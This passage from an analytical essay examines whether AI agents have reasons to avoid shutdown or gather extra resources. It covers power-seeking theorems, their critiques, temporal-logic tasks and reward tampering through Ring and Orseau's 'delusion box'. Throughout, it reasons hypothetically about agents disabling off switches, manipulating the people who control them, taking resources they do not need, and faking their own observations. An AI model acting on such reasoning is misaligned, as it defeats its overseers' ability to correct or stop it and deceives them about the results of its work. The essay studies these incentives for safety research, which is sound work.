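With ten later steps and two actions, the chance is 1,024 in 1,025 if the memory records none of the ineffective actions. It falls to 97 percent if the memory records five of them, 2/3 if it records nine, and 1/2 if it records all ten. Memory removes the asymmetry only if it records the agent's own ineffective actions.

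A reward machine has the same effect as the other kinds of memory. If its labels describe only events that the robot can cause while on, its extra states add to the reasons for staying on. If its labels also cover commands sent by a robot whose motors are disconnected, it can make the count for being off equal to the count for being on. Ordinary records, such as security camera footage, mostly capture only what the robot does while on, since a robot that has stopped moving adds nothing new to the footage.

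The boundary between the domains also depends on what counts as an observation. If the robot's observation always includes its last action, even while it is off, a goal over observation histories can make every distinction that a goal over action-observation histories can.

### Options that power cannot rank

In these counts, all permutations of a goal are equally likely. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses a similar assumption to represent ignorance about an agent's goals. In his model, an agent moves through a finite decision tree to one of at least three final outcomes, and maximises expected utility. Its utility function is random, and swapping the utilities of two outcomes doesn't change how likely a function is. Every range of utility functions has a nonzero probability, and the agent is almost certain to prefer some outcomes to others.

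Tarsney measures power by the lotteries over outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one position in the tree offers every lottery that another does and at least one more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and would accept at least a small risk to get there. Tarsney applies this to survival. An agent that no longer exists has only one lottery left, and it could probably have got the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing.

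The argument for convergent subgoals depends on what goals range over. If goals rank only what happens in the world, shutting down and staying on idly can lead to the same outcome. If they rank observation histories, the outcomes differ, because a robot that stays on idly still sees the room and one that shuts down sees nothing. Neither staying on nor shutting down then offers all the lotteries that the other does, so we can compare them only after swapping some outcomes.

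Even when swapping outcomes turns one set of options into part of a larger set, agents aren't always more likely to choose the larger set. In an example of Tarsney's, going up leads to outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the lottery from going up into the first of these, so going down offers more options. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up and an agent with the opposite preference goes down, so the two choices are equally likely.

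Some options can't be ranked at all without more information about the agent. Suppose there are ten outcomes and two buttons. The first button lets the agent rule out one outcome and makes the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/4 and leaves each of the others at 1/12. Imagine one agent that gives a utility of 1 to nine of the outcomes and 0 to the tenth, and another that gives 1 to a single outcome and 0 to the rest:

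| Agent | First button | Second button |
|---|---|---|
| Likes nine outcomes | 1 | 11/12 |
| Likes one outcome | 1/9 | 1/4 |

An agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of random agents in general.

The same difficulty arises for action-observation histories if the environment involves chance. Suppose a robot that stays on sees the result of a coin toss and then either beeps or stays silent. A robot that is off chooses between the same two actions, but it sees nothing and its choice has no effect. Suppose also that each history has the same independent chance of being one the agent likes. If the agent likes very few histories, staying on is better about twice as often as shutting down, because it gives access to four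 histories instead of two. If the agent dislikes very few, shutting down is better about twice as often, because staying on exposes the agent to two possible toss results, either of which might leave it with no history it likes. The even split in Turner's comparison is therefore a result about deterministic environments.

Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence may not predict much in a world where gaining power is risky and closes off other options. It would predict more for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with nearly any goal would find such power attractive, unless getting it had very large downsides or the agent already expected to do well without it.

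He leaves open what happens if agents also have preferences about their own actions, but suggests that they might still favour power on balance, since if we know nothing about an agent, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it. This reasoning works if the preference about actions is added separately to the value of the outcomes. In the three-step example, suppose the robot values its observation history and is also equally likely to like or dislike the act of shutting down. If the utilities are independent, the chance that it stays on is between 1/2 and 4/5. An unrestricted goal over action-observation histories also includes preferences about every ineffective action after shutdown, and these preferences bring the chance down to exactly 1/2.

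### Counting sheep

Thorstad challenges the counting itself with the Dreamland Problem. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by the theorem of Turner and colleagues, most reward functions favour going there.

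The arithmetic is the same as in the three-step example. With observation histories, there are four outcomes if the robot is on and one if it is off. Splitting the single off outcome into four reduces the chance that staying on is best to 1/2, and splitting it into eight reduces it to 1/3. Defining goals over action-observation histories is one way to split it.

Thorstad sees two possible responses. One is that a sophisticated agent would value all the Dreamland states about equally. But then we learn little from counting states, and we can no longer infer that agents will avoid shutdown just because it is a single state. The other is that most agents would go to Dreamland, in which case designers have an easy way to make them harmless.

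The first response is more plausible. A robot that wants to deliver coffee has no reason to care which sheep it is counting. A meaningful count therefore depends on which differences matter to the agent's goal, and we can't learn that from the environment alone. This is a serious problem for a general theorem about most goals, but it doesn't make the coffee robot any more willing to shut down, because every state in Dreamland is equally useless for delivering coffee.

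Thorstad also argues that the theorems establish much less than arguments about catastrophic risk require. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, an agent might find power useful without pursuing it at everyone else's expense. Proving that most goals favour avoiding shutdown therefore doesn't show that they favour disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

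### Realistic goals are not random

Thorstad also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design the agent. Suppose someone can help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most permutations of the correct moral values would favour something other than helping, but that is no reason to expect a reasonably moral person to do anything else. Turner and colleagues note that some goals in an orbit may be much more likely than others, since designers usually try to choose a good reward function, but they reply that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

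Without the assumption that goals are random, the simple counts may be wrong in either direction. They may understate the reasons to stay on. People mostly want machines to achieve things in the world, such as clean kitchens and delivered coffee. Such goals are a tiny share of all possible goals over action-observation histories, because they ignore actions that have no effect. If training tends to produce them anyway, the 1/2 figure is irrelevant. In the three-step example, if the goal ignores what the robot does while off but can still favour any observation history, the chance returns to 4/5.

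The counts may also overstate those reasons. A designer could assign a utility of 0 to every history in which the robot disables its off switch, and a positive utility that depends on the final state to every other history. This goal takes one sentence to describe, even though it ranges over histories that include actions. A robot with this goal has no reason to disable the switch, though it might still manipulate the people who control the switch. Someone could also give an agent a goal over states that ranks being off highest.

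A preference for simple goals can undermine the counting argument because, although swapping two outcomes is a simple operation, describing a particular swap takes information. Suppose each additional bit in a goal's shortest description makes the goal half as likely. A simple goal that favours shutdown might have 1,024 swapped versions that favour staying on. Picking out one of them can take ten bits, which would make each version 1,024 times less likely than the original. Together, they would then be only as likely as the original, and less likely still if describing the environment and the swap took more bits. The number of swaps therefore doesn't prove that simple goals favour staying on, though they might do so for other reasons.

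Turner has since said that his comparison of goal domains is mathematically correct but has little practical relevance to alignment. He objects that it treats the agent as optimal and the reward function as the agent's goal.

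## Do tasks that can be completed avoid the incentive to gather resources?

Designers usually want a robot to do a task that ends, such as delivering a package or cleaning a floor, rather than pursue a goal picked at random from every possible ranking of outcomes. We might hope that an agent with such a task would gather only the resources it needs and then stop. Temporal logic is a good way to test this, because a formula specifies exactly which histories count as success.

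We assume for now that the agent always knows the full state of the world and actually maximises the probability of satisfying its formula, the standard objective that Yang and colleagues analyse.

### Before and after delivery

Suppose a robot's task is F delivered, "eventually deliver the package". If the robot shuts down for good before delivery, its probability of success falls to 0. If nobody interferes, it succeeds 90 percent of the time. If there is a 20 percent chance that somebody permanently switches it off before delivery, its chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Disabling the switch would raise this to 0.90, so the robot has a reason to disable it even though switches don't appear in the formula.

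This reasoning assumes that nobody else would deliver the package. If a colleague would take over and succeed 95 percent of the time, the formula favours shutdown, because a delivery by anyone counts.

Once the package has arrived, the formula stays true whatever the robot does next. Shutting down, standing still and collecting every battery in the building all satisfy it equally well. The robot therefore has no reason to either resist or accept shutdown, and its behavior depends on how it breaks ties. If every training episode ended on delivery, the robot's behavior after delivery was never tested in training.

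### Tasks without an end point

Recurrence tasks can never be completed. A robot that must visit the kitchen infinitely often fails if it ever shuts down for good, even after a million visits. Any finite stock of batteries eventually runs out, so adding more batteries leaves the probability of success at 0. The robot needs a supply that never ends, such as a working socket.

An "always" task favours staying on only if shutting down would violate it. Balancing a pole on a cart favours staying on, because the pole falls when the controller is switched off. But a robot whose only task is never to enter the gallery can fully satisfy it by shutting down in the hall, as long as nobody carries it in.

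Tasks like balancing the pole can create an unlimited demand for resources. If the risk of dropping the pole stays constant, even at 1 percent a day, the probability of success is 0, the same as after shutdown. If the controller can instead halve the risk each day, starting at 1 percent, it has about a 98 percent chance of never dropping the pole. To have any chance of success, it must keep reducing the risk forever, and if each reduction takes more resources, it never has enough.

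### A second battery

Suppose the robot delivers the package with probability 0.90 on the supplied battery and 0.99 if it also takes a second battery from a shelf by the door. The formula doesn't penalise taking the second battery, so a pure maximiser takes it and raises the probability of delivery by 0.09.

Extra resources can't improve the robot's chance of success if it can already succeed with probability 1. For example, suppose the robot can return to its charger after a failed trip and try again, and each trip independently succeeds with probability 0.90. The chance that at least one of $n$ trips succeeds is $1 - 0.1^n$. This approaches 1 as $n$ grows, so a robot that keeps trying is certain to succeed eventually, with or without the second battery.

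The robot still has a reason to stay on, because it can only try again if it is running. It also has no reason to leave the second battery on the shelf, since taking the battery doesn't lower its chances of success. Certainty of success removes the incentive to gather resources, but it doesn't give the robot a reason to avoid gathering them.

### Thirty-two paperclips

So far the robot has known whether the package arrived. Bostrom argues that an agent without this certainty might acquire resources without limit even if its goal is "to make 32 paperclips". After making them, it can use spare resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications, and to correct any mistake. Each check is less useful than the one before, but the agent keeps checking, and acquiring the resources to do so, as long as acquiring them has no relevant downside for the agent and no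 other action has a higher expected utility.

This is compatible with the claim that every action ties after delivery, because the ties depend on the robot knowing that it has succeeded. A robot that sees only part of the world has to act on a belief state, a probability distribution over what might be true, which may never assign probability 1 to success.

Suppose the robot is 99 percent sure that it left the right package at the right office. Each check has a 90 percent chance of revealing a mistake if there is one, and the robot can then fix it:

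| Checks so far | Chance of an uncorrected mistake | Gain from the latest check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | – |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 |
| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.00009 |

The gains from repeated checks never reach zero, but they add up to no more than 0.01. If each check carries a penalty of 0.001, the robot makes one check and stops. If the penalty is one in a million, it makes only four, so even a tiny fixed penalty keeps the number of checks small. These figures assume that the checks fail independently. If the robot's camera has a fault, looking again with the same camera may reveal nothing, and the robot would need a different instrument.

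Checking is also worthless if the robot can't act on the result. According to Good's theorem, which Tarsney relates to seeking information as a convergent goal, free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility, but its value can be zero. Bostrom notes that information has no value to an agent if it will never affect the agent's decisions, unless the agent values knowledge for its own sake.

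Bostrom expects gathering more resources to be worth the effort for a sufficiently advanced agent. With self-replicating space probes, an agent could gather the resources of many star systems after one successful launch. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use those resources to compute better plans or build stronger defences. Discounting the future wouldn't necessarily stop it, because the agent would discount the resources needed to launch a probe in 100 million years along with the value of what the probe would collect. Bostrom also says that gathering more resources may often not be worth the effort for agents without such technology, and that competition from equally powerful agents may also make it not worthwhile.

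Thorstad points out that an agent can find power useful without pursuing it at everyone else's expense, and we can quantify this when a task has an upper limit on success. If delivering a package is worth 1, a robot that is already 99 percent sure of delivering it can gain at most 0.01 from any amount of extra resources. If the robot also cares about people, and counts disempowering them as a loss of more than 0.01, it won't do so to improve its chances of delivery. Bostrom's argument is therefore strongest for an agent that cares about nothing except its task.

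### Costs and deadlines

The designer could discourage the robot from taking the second battery by subtracting a penalty $c$ from its utility if it does. The robot then compares $0.99 - c$ with 0.90, and leaves the battery alone if $c$ is more than 0.09.

The penalty needed to stop the robot from borrowing a second battery depends on the situation. If the lift breaks down and the supplied battery now gives only a 50 percent chance of success, the second battery might add 0.40 to that probability, and a penalty of 0.10 no longer stops the robot. But because a probability can't rise by more than 1, any penalty above 1 is enough in every situation. No fixed penalty works for an agent that earns 1 for every delivery without limit, since a large enough supply of power could always earn it more than the penalty takes away. Tasks that can be completed therefore have an advantage, but a robot with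 such a high penalty would rather fail for certain than borrow a battery.

Deadlines work differently, because they limit what the robot can gather in time without removing its incentive to gather. Suppose a trip to the office takes 12 steps and fetching the second battery adds 6. With a deadline of 20 steps, the robot has time to fetch the battery, so it still does. With a deadline of 15, fetching the battery would make the robot late, so it sets off without it.

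Deadlines are more effective against endless checking. Once the 20 steps are over, the package either arrived on time or didn't, and the robot can't correct a failure. Further checks, and the resources for them, are then worthless to it. *Superintelligence 12*, a post for a reading group on Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, also suggests that long-term investment in infrastructure is less valuable when time horizons are short and goals need few resources.

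An instruction to deliver "as soon as possible" lacks this advantage. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a nine-step detour for the second battery is still worthwhile, because $0.99 \times 0.99^9$ is about 0.904, but a ten-step detour is not. Discounting therefore discourages long preparations. But if the robot might have left the package at the wrong office, a late correction still earns something, so the robot has a reason to keep checking.

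### Forbidding the act

A more direct approach is to add a clause such as "never take the second battery". Taking the battery then makes the formula false, so the robot doesn't take it. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (2018) uses temporal logic over finite histories to express restraining specifications of this general kind.

The clause doesn't cover substitutes, so if plugging into a socket in the corridor also raises the chance of success to 0.99, the robot does that instead. The designer could rule out the socket too by forbidding any use of power beyond the supplied charge. A comment on *Superintelligence 12* proposes a similar limit on the energy an AI may use, including all activity under its control. The limit still doesn't stop the robot from persuading a passer-by to carry the package, unless the passer-by's effort counts toward it.

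The designer might instead forbid all side effects. Another commenter proposes telling the AI to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone or disturbing the world. They argue that if an AI can't understand this restriction, there is no reason to think it can understand "make 10 paperclips" either. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) makes a related point by asking GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up research. This is evidence that a model can recognise an unstated restriction, but weak evidence about what it would do with real power.

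Adding a restriction can turn a task that can be completed into one that can't, even if the agent understands the restriction perfectly. "Deliver the package, and no decoration ever breaks" has no end point, because someone could still break a decoration after the delivery, so the robot would have a reason to stay and guard the gallery. If the clause covers only decorations that the robot itself breaks, the robot can ensure success by delivering the package without breaking any and then shutting down. A side-effect clause is therefore safer here if it covers the agent's own actions rather than the state of the world.

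Adding "then do nothing" to the task is an effective way to discourage re-checking. Suppose the formula requires the robot to stay idle once it has delivered the package. A robot that is 99 percent sure it has delivered the package satisfies the formula with probability 0.99 if it stops. If it checks again, it violates the formula in the 99 percent of cases where the package has already arrived, so it stops. But it also has more reason to prepare before delivery, because it can't retry afterward. It still takes the second battery, and it might set up another machine to do the checking later.

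### Choosing among good-enough plans

The designer could also ask for a success rate that is good enough rather than the highest possible. With a threshold of 0.90, both plans pass and the robot is indifferent between them, but a threshold of 0.91 forces it to take the second battery. A designer who overestimates the supplied battery can therefore set a threshold that the robot can meet only by taking the second one.

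A comment on *Superintelligence 12* suggests accepting a range of certainty, such as 89 to 95 percent. If the robot aimed for a chance of success in this range, it couldn't simply take the second battery, which would give it a 99 percent chance. But it could take the battery and waste charge until its chance fell to 95 percent.

Turner and Tadepalli study an agent that chooses with equal probability among all options whose expected utility meets a threshold. They call this satisficing, and prove that it is retargetable too. So in the Pac-Man example, at least twice as many utility functions in each orbit favour survival as favour death.

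For the six ways of assigning utilities of 10, 5 and 0, the exact numbers depend on the threshold:

| Threshold | Survival more likely | Equally likely | Death more likely | Average chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 of 6 | 0 | 2 of 6 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 6 of 6 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |

Turner and Tadepalli use a threshold of 3. They state that two-thirds of the six utility functions favour survival, but by their figures only one-third do, and the rest are ties. The theorem still holds because none of the functions favours death. Lowering the threshold changes how often survival and death are tied, but not the average chance of survival.

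The battery example shows why random choice is a problem. Suppose one acceptable plan uses only the supplied battery, and four others use the spare battery, the socket, a charging dock and another robot's power pack respectively. A robot that chooses at random gathers extra power 80 percent of the time, though it doesn't need to. The figure falls if we count three routes to the office as separate plans for the supplied battery only, since there are then three plans without extra power and four with it. But if the same three routes are available with each source of extra power, there are 12 plans with it and the figure returns to 80 percent.

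The theorem extends to any rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities, such as choosing the plan with a value closest to 0.90. A designer can avoid it with a rule that uses other information, such as choosing the plan that uses the least power among those with at least a 90 percent chance of success. The robot would then leave the second battery on the shelf. This rule has the same weakness as a penalty, because the designer must decide what counts as using power.

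### A random destination

The counting argument from the previous section gives a different result for tasks that can be completed. Suppose a robot starts in a hall at the end of a corridor, with eight rooms at distances of 1 to 8 steps. Its task is "eventually reach $g$", where $g$ is equally likely to be the hall, any of the eight rooms, or the off state. The robot can enter the off state at any time but can never leave it.

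Staying on is strictly better than shutting down now for the eight goals that require the robot to reach another room. For the other two goals, both choices are equally good. The robot has already reached the hall, and if its goal is to be off, it can shut down later just as well as now.

However, the reason to stay on is temporary. If the robot goes straight to its destination, only five of the ten possible goals still require it to be on after three steps, and none do after eight. If the supplied battery lasts five steps, only the three furthest rooms require a second battery, because the robot can already achieve the other seven goals with certainty.

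These proportions depend on the size of the building. With 98 rooms along the corridor and the same battery, 93 of the 100 possible goals would require more power. Most goals drawn at random from a large world are out of reach, but people usually give a robot tasks that it can almost do with the equipment it has. Counting random destinations therefore probably overstates how often ordinary tasks require more resources.

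Most avoidance tasks, by contrast, favor shutting down. Suppose the task is "never be in $b$", where $b$ is one of the same ten states, and a robot that stays on has some chance of straying into any of the rooms. Shutting down in the hall is then best if $b$ is any of the eight rooms, and worse only if $b$ is the off state. If $b$ is the hall, the robot has already failed.

As with goals over action-observation histories, the reason to stay on disappears if the formula refers only to commands the robot can still send with its motors disconnected, such as "eventually send the command to beep".

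### The lack of direct experiments

A limited search found no experiment that measures whether agents trained on temporal-logic tasks gather spare resources or avoid shutdown. Researchers usually measure how well the agents complete their tasks. In *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, the best agent averaged 1.000 on one group of avoidance tasks, compared with 0.908 for DeepLTL. Scores like these don't show whether an agent took more than it needed.

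Researchers could test this directly by adding an optional battery and an off switch to one of these environments and recording how the agent treats them before and after it completes its task. They should include some tasks that the agent can already complete with certainty. A pure maximiser would gain nothing from the battery there, so if the agent consistently took it anyway, something other than the formula would have to be causing the habit.

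## What do value functions range over when the agent sees only part of the world?

A delivery robot that keeps checking on its package acts on its beliefs, but its goal concerns where the package actually is. Reinforcement learning has a similar distinction between the reward function, which scores what happens, and the value function, which estimates how much reward is still to come. If an agent can't observe the full state of the world, its value function needs some other input, such as the history so far, even when the reward depends only on the state. We therefore can't infer the domain of an agent's goal from the domain of its value function.

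### Hidden states and belief states

The standard model of this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it as an MDP with an added set of observations. Each action $a$ leads to a new state $s'$, and the agent then receives an observation $o$ with probability $O(o \mid s', a)$ instead of the state itself.

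An agent that knows how the environment works can summarise its history as a belief state $b$, which gives each state $s$ a probability $b(s)$. After an action $a$ and an observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s', a)\,\sum_s p(s' \mid s, a)\,b(s)}{p(o \mid b, a)}.$$

The sum predicts how the world has changed. The factor in front of it raises the probability of states that make the observation likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

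Kaelbling and colleagues note that once the agent has the correct belief state, no further information about its past would help it earn more reward. Two histories that lead to the same belief therefore have the same optimal value. The Bellman equation becomes

$$V^*(b) = \max_a \Bigl[\sum_s b(s)R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_o p(o \mid b,a)\,V^*(b')\Bigr],$$

where $b'$ is the updated belief for each $o$. The reward $R(s,a)$ still depends only on the hidden state and the action.

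### Listening for a tiger

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with an agent in front of two doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a prize. The agent gets a reward of −100 for opening the tiger's door and +10 for opening the other. It can also listen, for a reward of −1, and it hears the tiger on the correct side 85 percent of the time.

At first, the tiger is equally likely to be on either side. If the first report is "left", the probability that the tiger is on the left becomes

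$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.85}{0.5 \times 0.85 + 0.5 \times 0.15} = 0.85.$$

A second "left" raises it to

$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.85}{0.85 \times 0.85 + 0.15 \times 0.15} \approx 0.97,$$

whereas a "right" would return it to 0.5. If the tiger is on the left with probability $b$, opening the right door pays $10b - 100(1-b)$ on average. That is −6.5 after one report and about 6.7 after two that agree.

In the original problem, the tiger moves to a random door after each opening and the game continues. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose instead that the game ends when the agent opens a door, with $\gamma = 0.9$. After one report, the next one agrees with it 74.5 percent of the time. If $V_0$ and $V_1$ are the values before any report and after one, then

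$$V_0 = -1 + 0.9\,V_1, \qquad V_1 = -1 + 0.9\,(0.745 \times 6.68 + 0.255\,V_0).$$

Solving these gives the last column:

| Reports so far | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Average payoff for opening the right door | Best action | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | −45 | listen | 2.7 |
| left | 0.85 | −6.5 | listen | 4.1 |
| left, left | 0.97 | 6.7 | open the right door | 6.7 |

The tiger stays in the same place throughout, but the value more than doubles. An agent that could see the tiger would have a value of 10 from the start. In the kitchen example, the value of the hall depended on the past because the reward did, whereas here the past matters only as evidence about where the tiger is now.

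The agent can behave optimally without calculating probabilities. In the repeated game, Kaelbling and colleagues found that the best policy is to listen until one side is ahead by two reports, which requires only a small counter. If each report is only 65 percent accurate, the agent needs a lead of five, which requires a larger counter.

The reward term in the Bellman equation for beliefs is an average over the states the agent considers possible, so the agent, as Kaelbling and colleagues put it, "appears to be rewarded for merely believing that it is in good states". They reply that the belief state comes from a correct model of the environment, so the average is the true expected reward, but this fails if the model is wrong. Suppose the agent's microphone is broken and reports "left" or "right" at random. After two "left" reports, the agent expects a reward of 6.7 from opening the right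 door, but the true expected reward is −45.

### What trained networks remember

Exact belief states are often impractical to compute because they require a model of the environment and a probability for every state. Most trained agents instead learn a summary of the past. A recurrent neural network keeps a vector of numbers and updates it after each action and observation. A transformer, the kind of network used in today's language models, takes a long stretch of the history as input and learns which parts to use.

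*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) calls the agent's summary its agent state. If the summary leaves out too much, the same agent state can occur with different beliefs. This is called aliasing. Suppose the tiger agent remembers only the latest report, which was "left". The probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.97 if the report before it was also "left" and 0.5 if it was "right". The agent should open a door in the first case and listen in the second, but its memory is the same in both.

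Lambrechts and colleagues list many training methods that try to make the summary encode the belief state. This suggests that researchers want networks to encode it, but is only weak evidence that they do. Performance is better evidence. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, trained agents on eight navigation tasks that require gathering and remembering information. Agents that received only their last two or four actions and observations did poorly on most of the tasks. An agent that received its whole history did much better on five tasks and failed on the other three. Its network must have retained something useful from further back, but, like the tiger agent's counter, this could have been far less than a full belief state.

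Language-model agents may be further from acting on belief states. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, point out that such an agent can act differently after two histories with the same belief state, because it responds to the text of the history, including its order and formatting. They wrote a separate program that calculates the belief state and passes only the result to the language model. They tested this system against six alternatives, including a language model that described its own uncertainty in words, on the tiger problem and a simulated cyberattack, and report better returns, more accurate beliefs and more consistent decisions. This suggests that language models don't reliably work out the belief state from text, although the experiments didn't measure what the models' internal states encode. A model given the correct belief may also fail to choose the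 best action.

### Values for hidden states

Many training methods use two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates values. The agent needs only the actor after training, so the critic can use information that the agent will never have. In a simulation, for example, the designer knows where the tiger is and can include its location in the critic's input. Researchers call a critic with this extra information an asymmetric critic.

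Baisero and Amato show that the value of the hidden state alone is generally ill-defined, even though the reward depends on nothing else about the past. Suppose the tiger is on the left. An agent that has heard "left" twice will open the right door and earn 10, while one that has heard "right" twice will open the left door and lose 100. The value of "tiger on the left" would have to be an average over all the histories the agent might have had, but the probability of each history depends on how much time has passed, which the state doesn't record. A critic trained on samples will still produce a number, but the number it should converge to changes with the data.

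Even with a fixed way of averaging, the estimates are usually biased. The two doors are symmetrical, so a symmetrical average gives both hidden states the same value $v$. The critic's estimate is then $v$ after every history, although the correct values in the table are 2.7, 4.1 and 6.7. This estimate reflects the penalty for listening but not the benefit.

Baisero and Amato solve this by giving the critic both the history and the hidden state. After two "left" reports, the value is 10 if the tiger is on the left and −100 if it is on the right. Weighting these by the belief state gives the correct value of 6.7, and they prove that this weighting gives the correct value for any policy in any POMDP. In their experiments, the critic with only the hidden state failed completely on four of the eight tasks and was competitive on one. The critic with both inputs matched or beat the others on every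 task, and was the only one to solve two tasks in which the agent must first visit a priest to find out which way leads to heaven.

Lambrechts and colleagues explain part of this advantage for agents with imperfect memory by deriving an upper bound on the critic's error. If the critic receives only the agent state, the bound includes an aliasing term. This term grows with the gap between the true belief and the best belief that the agent state supports. For the agent that remembers only its latest report, the best supported belief is 0.85, whether the true belief is 0.97 or 0.5. The term disappears if the critic also receives the hidden state.

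The result covers only critics that are linear in fixed features and agents whose memory-update rule is fixed during training, whereas most current agents learn both the features and the rule. The estimate of how to improve the policy has another error term, which may be larger with the asymmetric critic. The agent also still can't tell the two cases apart when it acts.

A designer can therefore train an agent on the tiger problem with a value function over histories, beliefs, or histories paired with hidden states. The reward function is the same in all three cases, and what the trained agent's goal ranges over is a separate question.

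### A clean kitchen or a picture of one

Suppose a designer trains a robot with a camera to clean a kitchen. The robot might learn a goal about the hidden state (the kitchen is clean), about its observations (the camera shows a clean kitchen), or about an estimated feature of the hidden state (the kitchen is probably clean, judging by the images).

These goals recommend different behaviour if the robot can tape a photo of a clean kitchen over its lens. Say that cleaning works 90 percent of the time, the camera is otherwise accurate, and the kitchen stays dirty if the robot uses the photo:

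| What the goal scores | Clean the kitchen | Tape up the photo |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the kitchen is clean | 0.9 | 0 |
| Whether the final image shows a clean kitchen | 0.9 | 1 |
| Estimated chance that it is clean, taking images at face value | 0.9 | 1 |
| Estimated chance that it is clean, allowing for the photo | 0.9 | 0 |

The last two rows differ because of the estimator. If the estimate accounts for everything the robot has done, the robot can't expect to raise it by deceiving itself, so maximizing the estimate leads to the same actions as the goal about the kitchen. If the estimate doesn't account for the photo, maximizing it leads to the same actions as the goal about images.

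Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study this kind of tampering in a more general setting. Their agents have access to a "delusion box", which sits between the environment and the agent's senses. At each step, the agent can send the box a program that turns the real observation into any other. The box starts out by passing observations on unchanged. Ring and Orseau consider four ideal agents, too powerful for any real computer to run, and argue informally about what each would do:

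- A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it programs the box to show the maximum reward.
- A goal-seeking agent wants a certain sequence of observations as soon as possible, so it has the box produce them.
- A prediction-seeking agent wants to predict its next observation correctly, so it has the box produce something predictable.
- A knowledge-seeking agent wants observations that rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible. It learns little from observations that it wrote itself, so it doesn't keep using the box.

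The reinforcement-learning agent may use the box even if it is unsure that the box exists. Let $P$ be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward without using it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Trying the box earns at least $P$ on average. Not trying it earns at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if rewards are perfect whenever there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box once $P$ exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$, which is 2/3 if the average reward is 0.5. For the goal-seeking agent, each step of delay halves the value of success. If the real route takes ten steps and one false observation is enough, it uses the box once $P$ exceeds 1/512.

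All four utility functions take histories as input, so these arguments don't show that an agent with a goal about the hidden state would use the box. An agent with a goal over action-observation histories could also avoid the box if its goal gave a utility of 0 to any history in which a program changes an observation, much as the earlier goal ruled out disabling the off switch. Outside this model, though, it is hard to list every action that amounts to tampering.

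An agent that controls its own observations may still have a reason to survive. Ring and Orseau also consider environments that can rewrite the agent's code, including a special case where the only possible replacement is a simple program that always has the box output zero. The best reinforcement-learning agent then receives the maximum reward exactly as long as its own code is intact, so it behaves like an agent whose only goal is to survive. A robot whose goal is to see a clean kitchen, or a photo of one, also has to stay on, whereas the kitchen itself can stay clean after the robot shuts down.

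*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends calculating utility from the agent's model of the environment instead of directly from its observations. It acknowledges that the model must be accurate, but argues that an agent with an inaccurate model will have simpler problems first, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. This is true of large errors, but a model could be accurate about pistols and kitchens and still treat a taped-up photo as the real scene if nothing in training penalised that mistake.

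### When training can't tell the goals apart

Suppose that during training every state produces its own distinct observation, so that a function $\phi$ recovers the state from the observation. For any goal that gives each state a score $u(s)$, we can define a goal over observations by $w(o) = u(\phi(o))$. In every training episode,

$$\sum_t \gamma^t u(s_t) = \sum_t \gamma^t w(o_t).$$

Every policy earns the same return under both goals, so no amount of this data favours one over the other. Baisero and Amato prove a similar result for critics: a critic that uses only the hidden state is unbiased if states and observations correspond one to one and the agent responds only to its latest observation. The cleaning robot example needs only a weaker condition, that the camera shows a clean kitchen exactly when the kitchen is clean. This holds until the robot finds a photo of a clean kitchen.

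The designer could add photos to the training environment and base the reward on the actual kitchen. A robot that cared only about the final image would then do badly in training, because using the photo would earn no reward. But the rewards would still fit a goal over action-observation histories, such as "see a clean kitchen without having taped anything over the lens". Bowling and colleagues call a goal over the agent's own histories "subjective", and the designer's goal for the actual kitchen "objective", because it ranks what the designer observes.

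In fact, every reward on hidden states has an equivalent on histories. Baisero and Amato define the history reward as the average reward over the states that the agent's history leaves possible:

$$R(h,a) = \sum_s p(s \mid h)\,R(s,a).$$

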